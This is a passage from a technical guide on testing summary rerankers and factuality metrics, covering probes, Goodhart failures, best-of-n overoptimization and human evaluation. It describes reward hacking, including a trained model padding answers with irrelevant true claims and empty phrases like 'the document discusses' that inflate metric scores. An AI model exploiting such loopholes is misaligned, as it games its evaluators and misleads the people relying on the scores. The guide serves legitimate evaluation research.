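The whole gain disappears in the 250 matched pairs. The reranker tends to choose the candidate with the longer copied passages, which is usually the right one in this dataset, and it fails on the 150 pairs where that candidate is the wrong one. It does not follow this pattern perfectly, since a rule that always chose the candidate with the longer copied passages, and guessed in the matched pairs, would be right 72.5% of the time. With 250 matched pairs, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on those pairs runs from about 44% to 56%, so the test could have missed a small ability to spot errors.

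Every pair in this example has a right answer, so the reranker has the same room to improve in each row. Without human labels, the tester has to compare metric scores instead. Matched candidates usually differ less in score than unmatched ones, so the tester should expect a smaller gain and compare it with the gain from perfect selection among the same matched candidates.

Matching also has to avoid creating the opposite bias. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the correct answer in a pair had to be no longer than the wrong one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that this rule reversed the length bias, because always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. They also trained simple predictors on surface form alone, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. A tester should run such a predictor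 on any labelled pairs before using them, since a reranker could reach the same accuracy without judging quality.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found a real case in which metrics lost their accuracy once copying was similar. They used expert ratings of faithfulness for 16 CNN/DailyMail summarisers. On individual summaries, FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings but 0.59 with density, the average length of the copied passages. DAE, which checks the grammatical relations in a summary against the article, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. They then counted how often each measure put two systems in the same order as the raters:

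| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of accurate systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

Over all systems, neither metric did better than density alone. Among systems with short copied passages and ratings above 4.5 out of 5, both metrics and density did worse than guessing. Part of the drop occurred because systems with such similar ratings are hard to put in order, regardless of copying. Still, a version of FactCC that Durmus and colleagues trained to depend less on density correctly ordered 59.2% of the pairs of systems in this group.

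This weakens some of the evidence from the cross-metric test. Three of Pernes and colleagues' rerankers raised FactCC by 3.6 to 6.0 points on CNN/DailyMail, but part of the gain could come from choosing summaries that copy longer passages. To see how much of the gain remains, one could compare each reranker's choice with BART's first choice again, using only documents where the two summaries copy about equally.

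### Changing one thing at a time

Matching controls only for the features that the tester has measured. A minimal pair avoids this limit because the tester makes a single edit to a summary and scores both versions, so any difference in score must come from the edit.

Stiennon and colleagues used such pairs to test their reward models. When they reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. The reversed version has almost the same words and length, so a model that relied only on those features could not have picked the original so consistently. They also asked people to improve summaries with small edits. The model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%).

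The model was biased towards length, which that average does not show. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. When the improvement made the summary longer, the model did as well as people, at 89.2% against 88.6% in a slightly different version of the results. Testers should therefore separate edits by their effect on length. About 200 shortening edits are enough to detect a 14-point gap, which would be roughly three standard errors.

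Other probes used artificial summaries. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the version that was meant to be better:

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | The title, repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
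| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The last row probably shows a shortcut, which is to favor summaries that end with a question. Such an ending often suits Reddit posts because many of them ask for advice, but the posts in this test came from a forum where people only tell stories about their mishaps. The smaller model preferred the pointless question in about two thirds of cases. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was much worse at rejecting a repeated title, so a tester cannot assume that a larger reranker uses fewer shortcuts.

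### Harmless edits as a control

A reranker that lowered its score after any edit would pass every test in which the edit introduces an error, so testers also need harmless edits, such as reordering words without changing the meaning. Chen and colleagues define invariance as the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity as the share of meaning-changing edits that change it. They prove that neither number limits the other. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

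In one study, seven language models judged whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Their average invariance was 0.945, but their average sensitivity was only 0.319. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time, and strengthening a quantifier, for instance from "some" to "all", changed it 44.5% of the time. Summaries can distort their sources in both ways, so these edits are worth testing on a reranker. However, the judges may do better at comparing two summaries. The researchers converted each judge's graded score into a verdict, so a small change in the right direction could count as a miss.

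Almost any edit will move a reranker's score slightly, so the tester needs to check whether the movement is large enough to change which summary is chosen. Suppose the best two candidates for a document typically differ by 0.30. If a paraphrase moves the score by 0.02 and a wrong month lowers it by 0.05, the score responds to the error, but the reranker will seldom reject a summary because of it. The tester can measure this by replacing the original summary with the edited one in the candidate set and counting how often the choice changes.

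Language models can write the edits, but people need to check them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three annotators read all 478 edits. For one type, which turned a single observation into a general statement, they agreed with the intended change in only 58% of cases. They also judged that about two thirds of a first batch of 46 edits meant to preserve the meaning had changed it, because the language model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which make an extra claim. An automatic filter for these phrases reduced the share to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about many edits that only added length, and the researchers excluded all edits of this type. Their invariance figure therefore covers format, style and word order, but not length, the feature that most often causes problems in summaries.

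*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) lists eight types of error that a tester can insert into summaries. Four affect readability (wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, spelling mistakes and shuffled order), and four affect accuracy (swapped names, wrong numbers or dates, wrong pronoun references, and negations or antonyms). Vasava and Jiang inserted these errors into CNN/DailyMail summaries and scored them with two language models trained as judges. One of the judges, Themis, typically gave a summary with a swapped name or a negation 2 out of 5, one with a wrong number 3, and one with a wrong tense 4. That order is reasonable, but the study does not estimate how often a judge misses an error. It was tracing how the models compute a rating, so it kept only the pairs of original and altered summaries in which the error had changed the rating. To estimate how often a judge misses errors, a tester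 also has to keep the pairs whose ratings did not change.

### Running the same probes on the target metric

If the reranker fails a probe, its metric may fail it too. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* tested six metrics on inaccurate summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits, and on GPT-4 rewordings meant to preserve the facts. A good metric's score should rise after a correction and hardly change after a rewording. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. If two candidates differed only in one corrected fact, a reranker that had learned QuestEval perfectly would therefore often fail to prefer the corrected one.

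Most of the other metrics failed differently. When the researchers left the error in place and appended a random sentence from the document, the scores often rose at least as much as after a real correction. This can happen when a metric simply averages over the words in a summary. Suppose 2 words of a 20-word summary have no support, so it scores 18/20, or 0.90. Correcting them would raise the score to 1.00. Appending 20 words copied from the document would raise it to 38/40, or 0.95, which is half the gain from the correction even though the error remains.

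Some metrics gave summaries higher scores when an empty phrase was added. The researchers took the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in them, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". Appending this fragment, or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document, raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. A tester can run the same search on the candidates a reranker ranks highest to find unlisted loopholes, then append each suspicious phrase to other summaries. This is especially useful when a current language model generates the candidates, because it might well begin a summary with "The document discusses".

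GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency, gave the most robust results. It ranked corrected summaries higher, and the empty phrases hardly affected its scores. But its scores depended partly on knowledge from outside the article. When researchers altered Wikipedia articles to contain false facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unsupported summaries of unaltered articles. If the target metric is a language model, the probes should therefore include documents with altered facts.

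A tester can also search for the text that a metric scores highest. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* did this for QuestEval by building summaries one article sentence at a time, always adding the sentence that raised the score most. On a dataset with 25 summarisation systems, these extracts had the best QuestEval score but ranked among the worst by ROUGE-2. The paper used ROUGE because new human ratings would have cost too much, so the result does not prove that readers would dislike the extracts. It does suggest that their coverage is poor, because ROUGE-2 had tracked human judgements of coverage fairly well on the same dataset.

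The paper also found that QuestEval scored the human-written references below the output of nearly all the systems. It interprets this as a bias towards machine-written text, which is plausible because the part of QuestEval that estimates how important a question is was trained on CNN/DailyMail, as the summarisers were. But human raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study also scored these references lower, at 5.54 out of 7 compared with 5.92 for T5's output. In 20 cases where raters strongly preferred the article's opening sentences to the reference, 13 references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Some of the low QuestEval scores may therefore be correct, and testers should check references before using them as the better summary in a pair.

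Searching freely for summaries that score highly also overstates the risk to a reranker, which can choose only from the candidates the generator writes. After a probe finds a loophole, the tester should count how many documents have a candidate that could benefit from it. If only 1% of documents have a candidate with an irrelevant copied sentence, that loophole can affect at most 1% of the reranker's choices.

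### Claims that are true but beside the point

A factuality score can also reward statements that are correct but useless. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined this problem in FactGRPO, a method that trains language models to write factual long answers. It splits an answer into claims and checks each against evidence. If $S$ of the $T$ claims have support, the main part of the reward is

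$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding five true claims that do not address the question raises the score to 13/16, or 0.81, which is almost as much as correcting one of the two false claims would raise it (9/11, or 0.82).

The average reward for biographies rose with the number of these filler claims. The full reward includes a relevance term, but it was too weak to change this pattern. Filler claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with FactGRPO, and Amatya and colleagues conclude that the model can exploit the reward by adding them.

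The evidence for a flaw in the reward is strong, but the evidence that training exploited it is weaker. FactGRPO included filler in 36% of its biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that produced long answers. The experiments also used less training than the original method, which gave the model less opportunity to exploit the flaw. The true shares may be lower, because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant. Two people checked a sample and found that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

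The same flaw can affect summaries. CTC consistency and FactCC do not measure whether a summary includes the important points. A reranker trained on either could learn to give a candidate a higher score for adding a correct but trivial detail, such as the weather on the day of a trial. To test for this, the tester adds a minor sentence from the document to one copy of each candidate, removes an equally long important sentence from another copy, and checks which copy scores higher. The document fully supports both copies, so a metric that measures only consistency should not favor the one with the important sentence.

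### Telling inherited flaws from added ones

With results for both the reranker and its metric, the tester can read each probe as follows:

| Metric responds correctly | Reranker responds correctly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither has this flaw |
| No | No | The reranker inherited the flaw |
| Yes | No | The reranker learned a shortcut, or never learned this part of the metric |
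| No | Yes | The reranker did not copy the flaw |

Suppose a tester appends an irrelevant copied sentence to 200 candidate summaries, and the metric's score rises for 160 of them and the reranker's for 165. If these are mostly the same candidates, the reranker probably inherited the flaw from the metric, and training on candidates from more generators would not remove it. If shortening a wordy sentence leaves the metric's score unchanged but lowers the reranker's score for 150 candidates, the reranker has its own preference for length.

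If the metric is reference-based, the tester must score both versions of a summary against the same reference and should average the results over many documents. An edit may lower ROUGE just by removing a word that happens to be in the reference, and the reranker isn't flawed if its score doesn't follow that change.

The regression on length, copying and the other features allows the same comparison without edits. The tester fits it once to the reranker's scores and once to the metric's, on the same candidates, and compares the coefficients. A single regression that predicts the reranker's score from both the features and the metric's score can make an inherited preference look like an added one. Suppose the metric's score is 0.5 times the length plus a part that the reranker cannot predict, and the reranker has learned everything it can, so its score is 0.5 times the length. Separate regressions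 give a length coefficient of 0.5 for both, which correctly suggests that the reranker inherited the preference. The combined regression gives 0.5 for length and zero for the metric, which wrongly suggests that the preference did not come from the metric.

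## Choosing from more candidates to see when quality stops rising

A reranker that does no harm with 8 candidates can fail with 800, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a summary that it badly overrates. Suppose one in 500 of a generator's summaries ends with an empty phrase, and the reranker overrates that phrase so much that it always chooses a summary with it if there is one. A pool of $n$ separately sampled candidates contains at least one such summary with probability $1-(1-1/500)^n$. For 8 candidates that is only 1.6%, so a tester who used pools of that size would hardly notice the flaw, but it rises to 12% for 64 candidates and 80% for 800.

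In best-of-n selection, a reranker keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled candidates. A tester raises $n$ step by step to find the point beyond which the score keeps rising but quality does not.

### How far selection moves from the generator

Selection makes some summaries more likely to reach the reader and others less likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this change, in units called nats. It is the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies a summary's probability, averaged over the summaries the system outputs.

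For best-of-n, the calculation needs only the order of the scores. Give every summary that the generator could write a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, according to its score. The best of $n$ candidates lies below percentile $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a summary at percentile $u$ by the derivative of $u^n$, which is $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is

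$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives about 1.20 nats for $n = 8$, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 6.63 for $n = 2048$. The derivation also shows that the factor never exceeds $n$, so if the generator writes a summary once in a million attempts, the reranker can choose it from 2,048 candidates at most 0.2% of the time.

The formula is exact if candidates never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general it is an upper bound. For example, if a generator writes only two different summaries of a document, each half the time, best-of-8 moves the output distribution by 0.67 nats instead of the formula's 1.20, and no value of $n$ can move it by more than 0.69. The divergence also doesn't measure direction, so a reranker that always chose the worst candidate would move the output as far as one that always chose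 the best.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table gives examples and tests that apply these categories to summaries.

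| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with summaries | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score | A candidate has a high ROUGE score because it happens to use the reference writer's words | Score the choices against a second reference: the gain shrinks but does not become a loss |
| Extremal | Extreme scores come from unusual summaries, for which the score no longer tracks quality | Copying usually goes with accuracy, but the very highest consistency scores go to summaries that copy one trivial sentence | Raise $n$: quality peaks and then falls |
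| Causal | Someone changes a feature that accompanied quality but did not produce it | Careful summaries tend to contain exact figures, so a developer tells the generator to include more of them, and the score rises but usefulness does not | Add the feature to existing summaries and ask readers whether they have improved |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the score | A company words its press release so that the highest-scoring summary repeats its advertising | Compare the choices on documents whose authors do and do not know how the score works |

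Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures also require someone to intervene, and adversarial failures require another party with its own goals. A reranker that only picks among a generator's candidates should therefore show mainly regressional and extremal failures.

The boundaries between these kinds of failure are not completely settled. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. They count selection by such a model as a causal failure, but expect it to look like a regressional one. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call it causal, because nobody has intervened. On either view, the practical advice is to test the model by lengthening a summary without adding information, which would expose its mistake.

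Extremal failure can arise in two ways. A metric's developers may have fitted it to a narrow range of summaries, so it is roughly right within that range and badly wrong outside it. Or the relation between quality and a feature the metric rewards, such as length, may change beyond some point, as when a summary is so long that readers stop finishing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour that typical outputs give no sign of. This is the main reason for testing with many more candidates than the final system will use.

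### The regressional case in numbers

Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates for a document. By the same calculation as in the QuestEval example, choosing the highest-scoring of 8 candidates raises the score by about 2.0 but quality by only about 1.0. Half the gain in score comes from error, although the chosen candidate is still much better than a random one.

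The general rule, which Gao and colleagues prove for normal errors, is that a candidate with score $s$ has an expected quality $q$ of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

where $e$ is the error. With equal variances the fraction is one half. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, the fraction is one fifth, and best-of-8 raises the score by 3.2 but quality by only 0.6. The noisier metric therefore reports a larger gain while delivering a smaller one.

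Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so adding candidates never lowers expected quality. The only drawbacks are the extra computation and an inflated estimate of the improvement. If a tester sees quality fall as $n$ grows, normally distributed, independent error cannot fully explain the drop.

### What heavy-tailed errors change

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors follow a normal distribution, an error of at least 4 standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of at least 2. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of the error might make it only 8 times rarer.

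A candidate's score is the sum of its quality and the metric's error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good summary with a fairly large error. If the error has a heavy tail, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary summary with an enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results for error that is independent of quality. As the score required of a candidate rises, expected quality eventually falls back to the generator's average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's. If the error's tail is light enough, expected quality keeps rising for as long as better outputs exist.

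*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the score as the goal plus an error, and reaches a similar conclusion. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they produce a strong form, in which score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest scores. A selector would then do better to avoid the highest-scoring candidates.

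Even errors of limited size can cause problems. The last column below adds rare large errors to the normal example. One candidate in 500, regardless of quality, gets 10 extra points.

| Candidates | Bound on the move from the generator (nats) | Score gain, normal errors | Quality gain, normal errors | Quality gain with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
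| 800 | 5.69 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

With 8 candidates, the two kinds of error are almost impossible to tell apart. With 800, the rare errors remove two thirds of the quality gain. The loss levels off after that because the pool tends to contain several overrated summaries, and the reranker picks one of the better ones. If the errors had a true heavy tail, the largest error would be much bigger than even the other large ones, and quality would keep falling towards the average.

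Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They used one of them, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. The other, smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens also looked approximately normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's did. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, on text that Llama would almost never write. This evidence is mildly reassuring, but it is about the scores, and the errors in them could be distributed differently. Kwa and colleagues' positive result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not the case in practice.

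Most summary metrics have a maximum, so their errors can't be unlimited. But with a metric such as CTC consistency, more pools contain several candidates close to the maximum as $n$ grows, and the differences that decide between them may have little to do with accuracy.

### Experiments with summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran the test with human judges and up to 2,048 candidates per Reddit post, generated by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They selected summaries by ROUGE or by one of three reward models trained on human preferences, and the judges rated the selected summaries at different values of $n$. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so the researchers could compare metrics with different scales at the same $n$.

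Selection by ROUGE peaked sooner than selection by any of the reward models, and at a much lower rate of human preference. It also seemed to decline much faster after the peak. Chance matches with the reference probably explain part of the low peak, but they would only slow the improvement, so the later decline implies that some summaries with the highest ROUGE scores were worse than those with good but lower scores.

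The same study also suggests that ROUGE becomes less useful as generators improve. It agreed with people on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from ordinary fine-tuned generators, but on only about 50%, which is chance, when both came from a generator trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with people on 62% of those pairs. A metric's accuracy on average output is therefore a poor guide to how many candidates one can use it to choose from before quality stops rising.

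Pernes and colleagues varied how many candidate summaries their rerankers chose from on CNN/DailyMail. With more candidates, each reranker scored higher on the metric it was trained on, though only slightly for ROUGE-L. Every reranker not trained on ROUGE-L scored lower on it. At first sight, this looks like over-optimisation, with the rerankers choosing summaries that have higher QuestEval or CTC scores but less coverage.

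But ROUGE-L also fell for BART without any reranker. Pernes and colleagues produced the candidates by beam search, with as many beams as candidates, so raising the number changed the search itself. The wider search found summaries that were more probable under BART but matched the references less well. To separate the reranker's effect from the search's, a tester would have to subtract BART's fall from each reranker's. The best-of-n formula does not apply either, because beam search does not draw its candidates independently. People did not rate summaries at the different candidate numbers, so the fall in ROUGE-L may not mean that the summaries got worse.

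### A curve fitted to best-of-n

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at many values of $n$, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then chose answers by the proxy score and measured the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

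$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the improvement reverses. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000, about 10 nats from the generator.

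With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. Eight candidates already give 80% of the peak gain, and 2,048 still give 92%. Quality falls slowly as candidates are added past the peak, because each further nat requires nearly three times as many. A tester who compared only 8 candidates with 2,048 would see an improvement and miss the peak between them.

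Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to extremal failure and part of the weaker initial gain to regressional failure. They also compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, so a better generator did not allow more selection before quality fell.

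The main weakness of this evidence is the gold model. It shares the GPT-3 architecture with the proxies, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and the curve cannot show any difference between the gold score and what people want. The answers also weren't summaries. The curve's general shape is likely to carry over to a summary reranker, but there is no reason to expect the same coefficients.

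### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. When quality rises and then falls, the paper defines a hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection changes the output more without improving it. Extrapolating from a small pilot is therefore risky, because quality that rises from 1 candidate to 4 may still fall with more, and an early decline may reverse.

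*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that with ordinary best-of-$n$ selection, quality rose and then fell as $n$ grew. With a modified score that marks down candidates unlike the reward model's typical inputs, quality kept rising. This supports the view that the fall is extremal, because marking down unusual candidates should not have prevented it if the errors had been spread evenly over all candidates.

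*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n remains open to exploitation even when quality is measured by win rate instead of an average. Win rate is the share of cases in which the chosen output beats an ordinary one, so a terrible output counts as just one loss, whereas a few of them can drag down an average. The paper's own variant of best-of-n removes the problem in theory, though it may be too conservative to be useful.

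In machine translation, Tan and colleagues found little sign of over-optimisation for high-resource languages. Scores on neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while scores on metrics of word or character overlap peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. For all five sizes of generator, raters of the Japanese translations scored the output chosen from 1,024 candidates higher than a single translation. The gap ranged from about 5 points out of 100 for the largest generator to 23 for the second smallest. But the raters saw only these two extremes, so quality could have peaked at 100 candidates and declined a little by 1,024 without affecting the ratings.

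### Plotting the curves

A tester needs to plot at least three quantities against $n$: the target metric, an independent metric and human preference. The reranker's own score is worth plotting too, but it rises with $n$ whatever happens to quality. The procedure is:

1. Sample a large number $N$ of candidates for each of several hundred documents, for example 1,024, independently and with fixed settings. Beam search is unsuitable because its candidates change with the number requested.
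2. Score every candidate with the reranker, the target metric and the independent metric.
3. For each $n$ from 1 upwards, doubling each time, calculate the average metric scores of the reranker's choice from $n$ candidates.
4. Ask readers to compare the choices at four or five values of $n$ with a randomly sampled candidate for the same document. The values should include some in the middle of the range.
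5. Plot the gains over $n = 1$ against $\log n$, dividing each metric's gain by its standard deviation among the candidates so that the curves share a scale.

Step 3 doesn't require new samples for each $n$. Instead of drawing random subsets, the tester can average over all possible ones. Number a document's candidates from 1 for the reranker's lowest score to $N$ for its highest. Candidate $r$ is the choice from a random subset of size $n$ with probability

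$$\binom{r-1}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

because the other $n-1$ members must all come from the $r-1$ candidates below it. Suppose there are four candidates, and from the reranker's favourite to its least favourite they score 60, 80, 70 and 40 on the independent metric. For $n = 2$, they are the choice with probabilities of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, so the expected score is 68.3. For $n = 1$, 3 and 4 it is 62.5, 65 and 60. The curve rises and then falls because the reranker's favourite is worse than its second and third choices. When $n$ is close to $N$, the estimate for each document depends on very few candidates, so it is best to sample more than the largest $n$ of interest.

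The combination of curves points to the likely cause:

| Target metric | Independent metric | Human preference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | More candidates still help |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The reranker overrates unusual candidates that its metric would reject |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The reranker has inherited a loophole in the target metric |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Both metrics share a flaw |
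| Rises | Falls | Rises | The independent metric is wrong, as the overlap metrics probably were for Japanese |

If the target metric needs no reference summary, the tester can repeat the procedure using the metric instead of the reranker to choose summaries. If human preference peaks at the same $n$ as before, the metric is probably responsible for the later decline. If it peaks later or not at all, the reranker has added errors of its own.

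### Selection compared with training the generator

A developer can also use a metric to train the generator. The metric's flaws can then cause more harm, because a feature that was very rare in the generator's output can become common. Training also makes causal failure possible, because the generator can learn to produce whatever feature the metric rewards. BRIO, the generator trained with a ranking loss based on ROUGE, may be an example.

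Training can move a generator much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than choosing from more candidates can. Stiennon and colleagues' final generators, trained by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, had moved 14 and 18 nats. Best-of-512 moves 5.2 nats at most, and reaching 18 would take about 180 million candidates per document. In a separate experiment with an earlier reward model, they trained generators to different degrees and had people compare their summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people preferred them less, until a higher reward went with worse summaries.

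However, the same KL divergence can do different amounts of harm under the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, and that its gains followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The two methods were much more similar at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, people rated outputs from the two methods about equally when the average reward was the same.

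A best-of-n curve can therefore give a rough idea, before training, of how far the target score can rise before human preference starts to fall. If preference peaked when the average score had risen by 3 points, a trained generator whose score has risen by much more than 3 has probably passed its peak too, whatever its KL divergence.

Methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

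## Comparing the reranker's choices with human judgements

A metric substitutes for a careful reader, so only careful readers can show where it is wrong and whether the reranker repeats its errors. In the Harwick swimming pool example, a second metric that averages over words would seem to confirm the reranker's choice of the summary with the wrong month, but a person who checked the month against the article would reject that summary.

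When the reranker makes a bad choice, the metric may have overrated the summary, or the reranker may have failed to follow the metric. Readers' judgements alone can't distinguish these causes, so the tester also needs the metric's scores for the same pairs of summaries that the readers compare.

### Designing the study

Readers should compare the reranker's choice with the summary that the system would have output for the same document without reranking. They should not know which is which, and the order should be random. If the two summaries are identical, the tester can record a tie without asking anyone.

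Judges need separate questions on consistency, relevance and fluency, because a fluent summary can win an overall comparison even if it leaves out important facts. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers rated human-written summaries and those of five recent large language models on scales from 1 to 5. The human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but they scored 0.13 to 0.25 lower on coherence than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

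Readers should also be able to declare a tie. Candidates from one beam search often state the same facts, and a forced choice between them would mostly measure differences in wording or add noise.

The instructions to raters should say how strict to be. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) asked raters yes-or-no questions and told them to answer "no" for even a slight deviation. Raters also marked the offending phrase in each unfaithful summary, so the researchers could later check what kinds of error their metric had missed.

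In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how many crowd workers a reliable label needs. Two people from their lab labelled the 140 sentences of 50 summaries as correct or incorrect, and each sentence also received 14 crowd labels. Agreement between the combined crowd labels and the lab's, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was substantial with three workers and levelled off at 0.74 with nine. Bhandari and colleagues used four workers per summary and then removed, for each document, the one who disagreed most often with the majority. They report agreement of 0.66 on a similar scale, but the filtering accounts for part of that.

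Adding readers makes each label more reliable, but adding documents improves the accuracy of the average result more. If two readers' verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, two readers on each of 100 documents provide as much information about the average as one reader on 133, but require as many judgements as one reader on 200.

A tester can learn more from the same number of judgements by oversampling pairs on which the reranker and its metric disagree. Suppose a reranker changes the output for 1,000 documents, and the metric scores its choice higher than the original for 800 of them and lower for 200. A random sample of 200 would include only about 40 of the disagreements, so the tester draws 100 documents from each group. Leaving out ties, readers prefer the reranker's choice in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The plain average is 50%, which would suggest that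 the reranker does not improve the summaries. Weighting the groups by their true sizes gives $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 = 56\%$, if ties are equally common in both. Readers usually prefer the original in the second group, so when the reranker and its metric disagree, the reranker is usually the one that is wrong.

### What two linguists found

Pernes and colleagues compared three systems in their 2022 study. One was BART's first choice, and another was the reranker trained on the sum of the two CTC scores, which chose among BART's candidates. The third was CLIFF, a rival summariser that learns to distinguish reference summaries from corrupted ones. Two specialists in linguistics each compared all three pairs of summaries for 30 documents from CNN/DailyMail and 30 from XSum. They did not know which system had written which summary, saw the summaries in random order and could declare ties.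 The table gives the share of the 60 judgements in each comparison that favoured each system, and the rest were ties:

| Verdict | CNN/DailyMail: consistency | Relevance | Fluency | XSum: consistency | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker better than BART | .13 | .30 | .24 | .15 | .12 | .30 |
| BART better than reranker | .07 | .18 | .18 | .13 | .12 | .07 |
| Reranker better than CLIFF | .12 | .45 | .32 | .10 | .08 | .07 |
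| CLIFF better than reranker | .20 | .35 | .27 | .27 | .28 | .08 |

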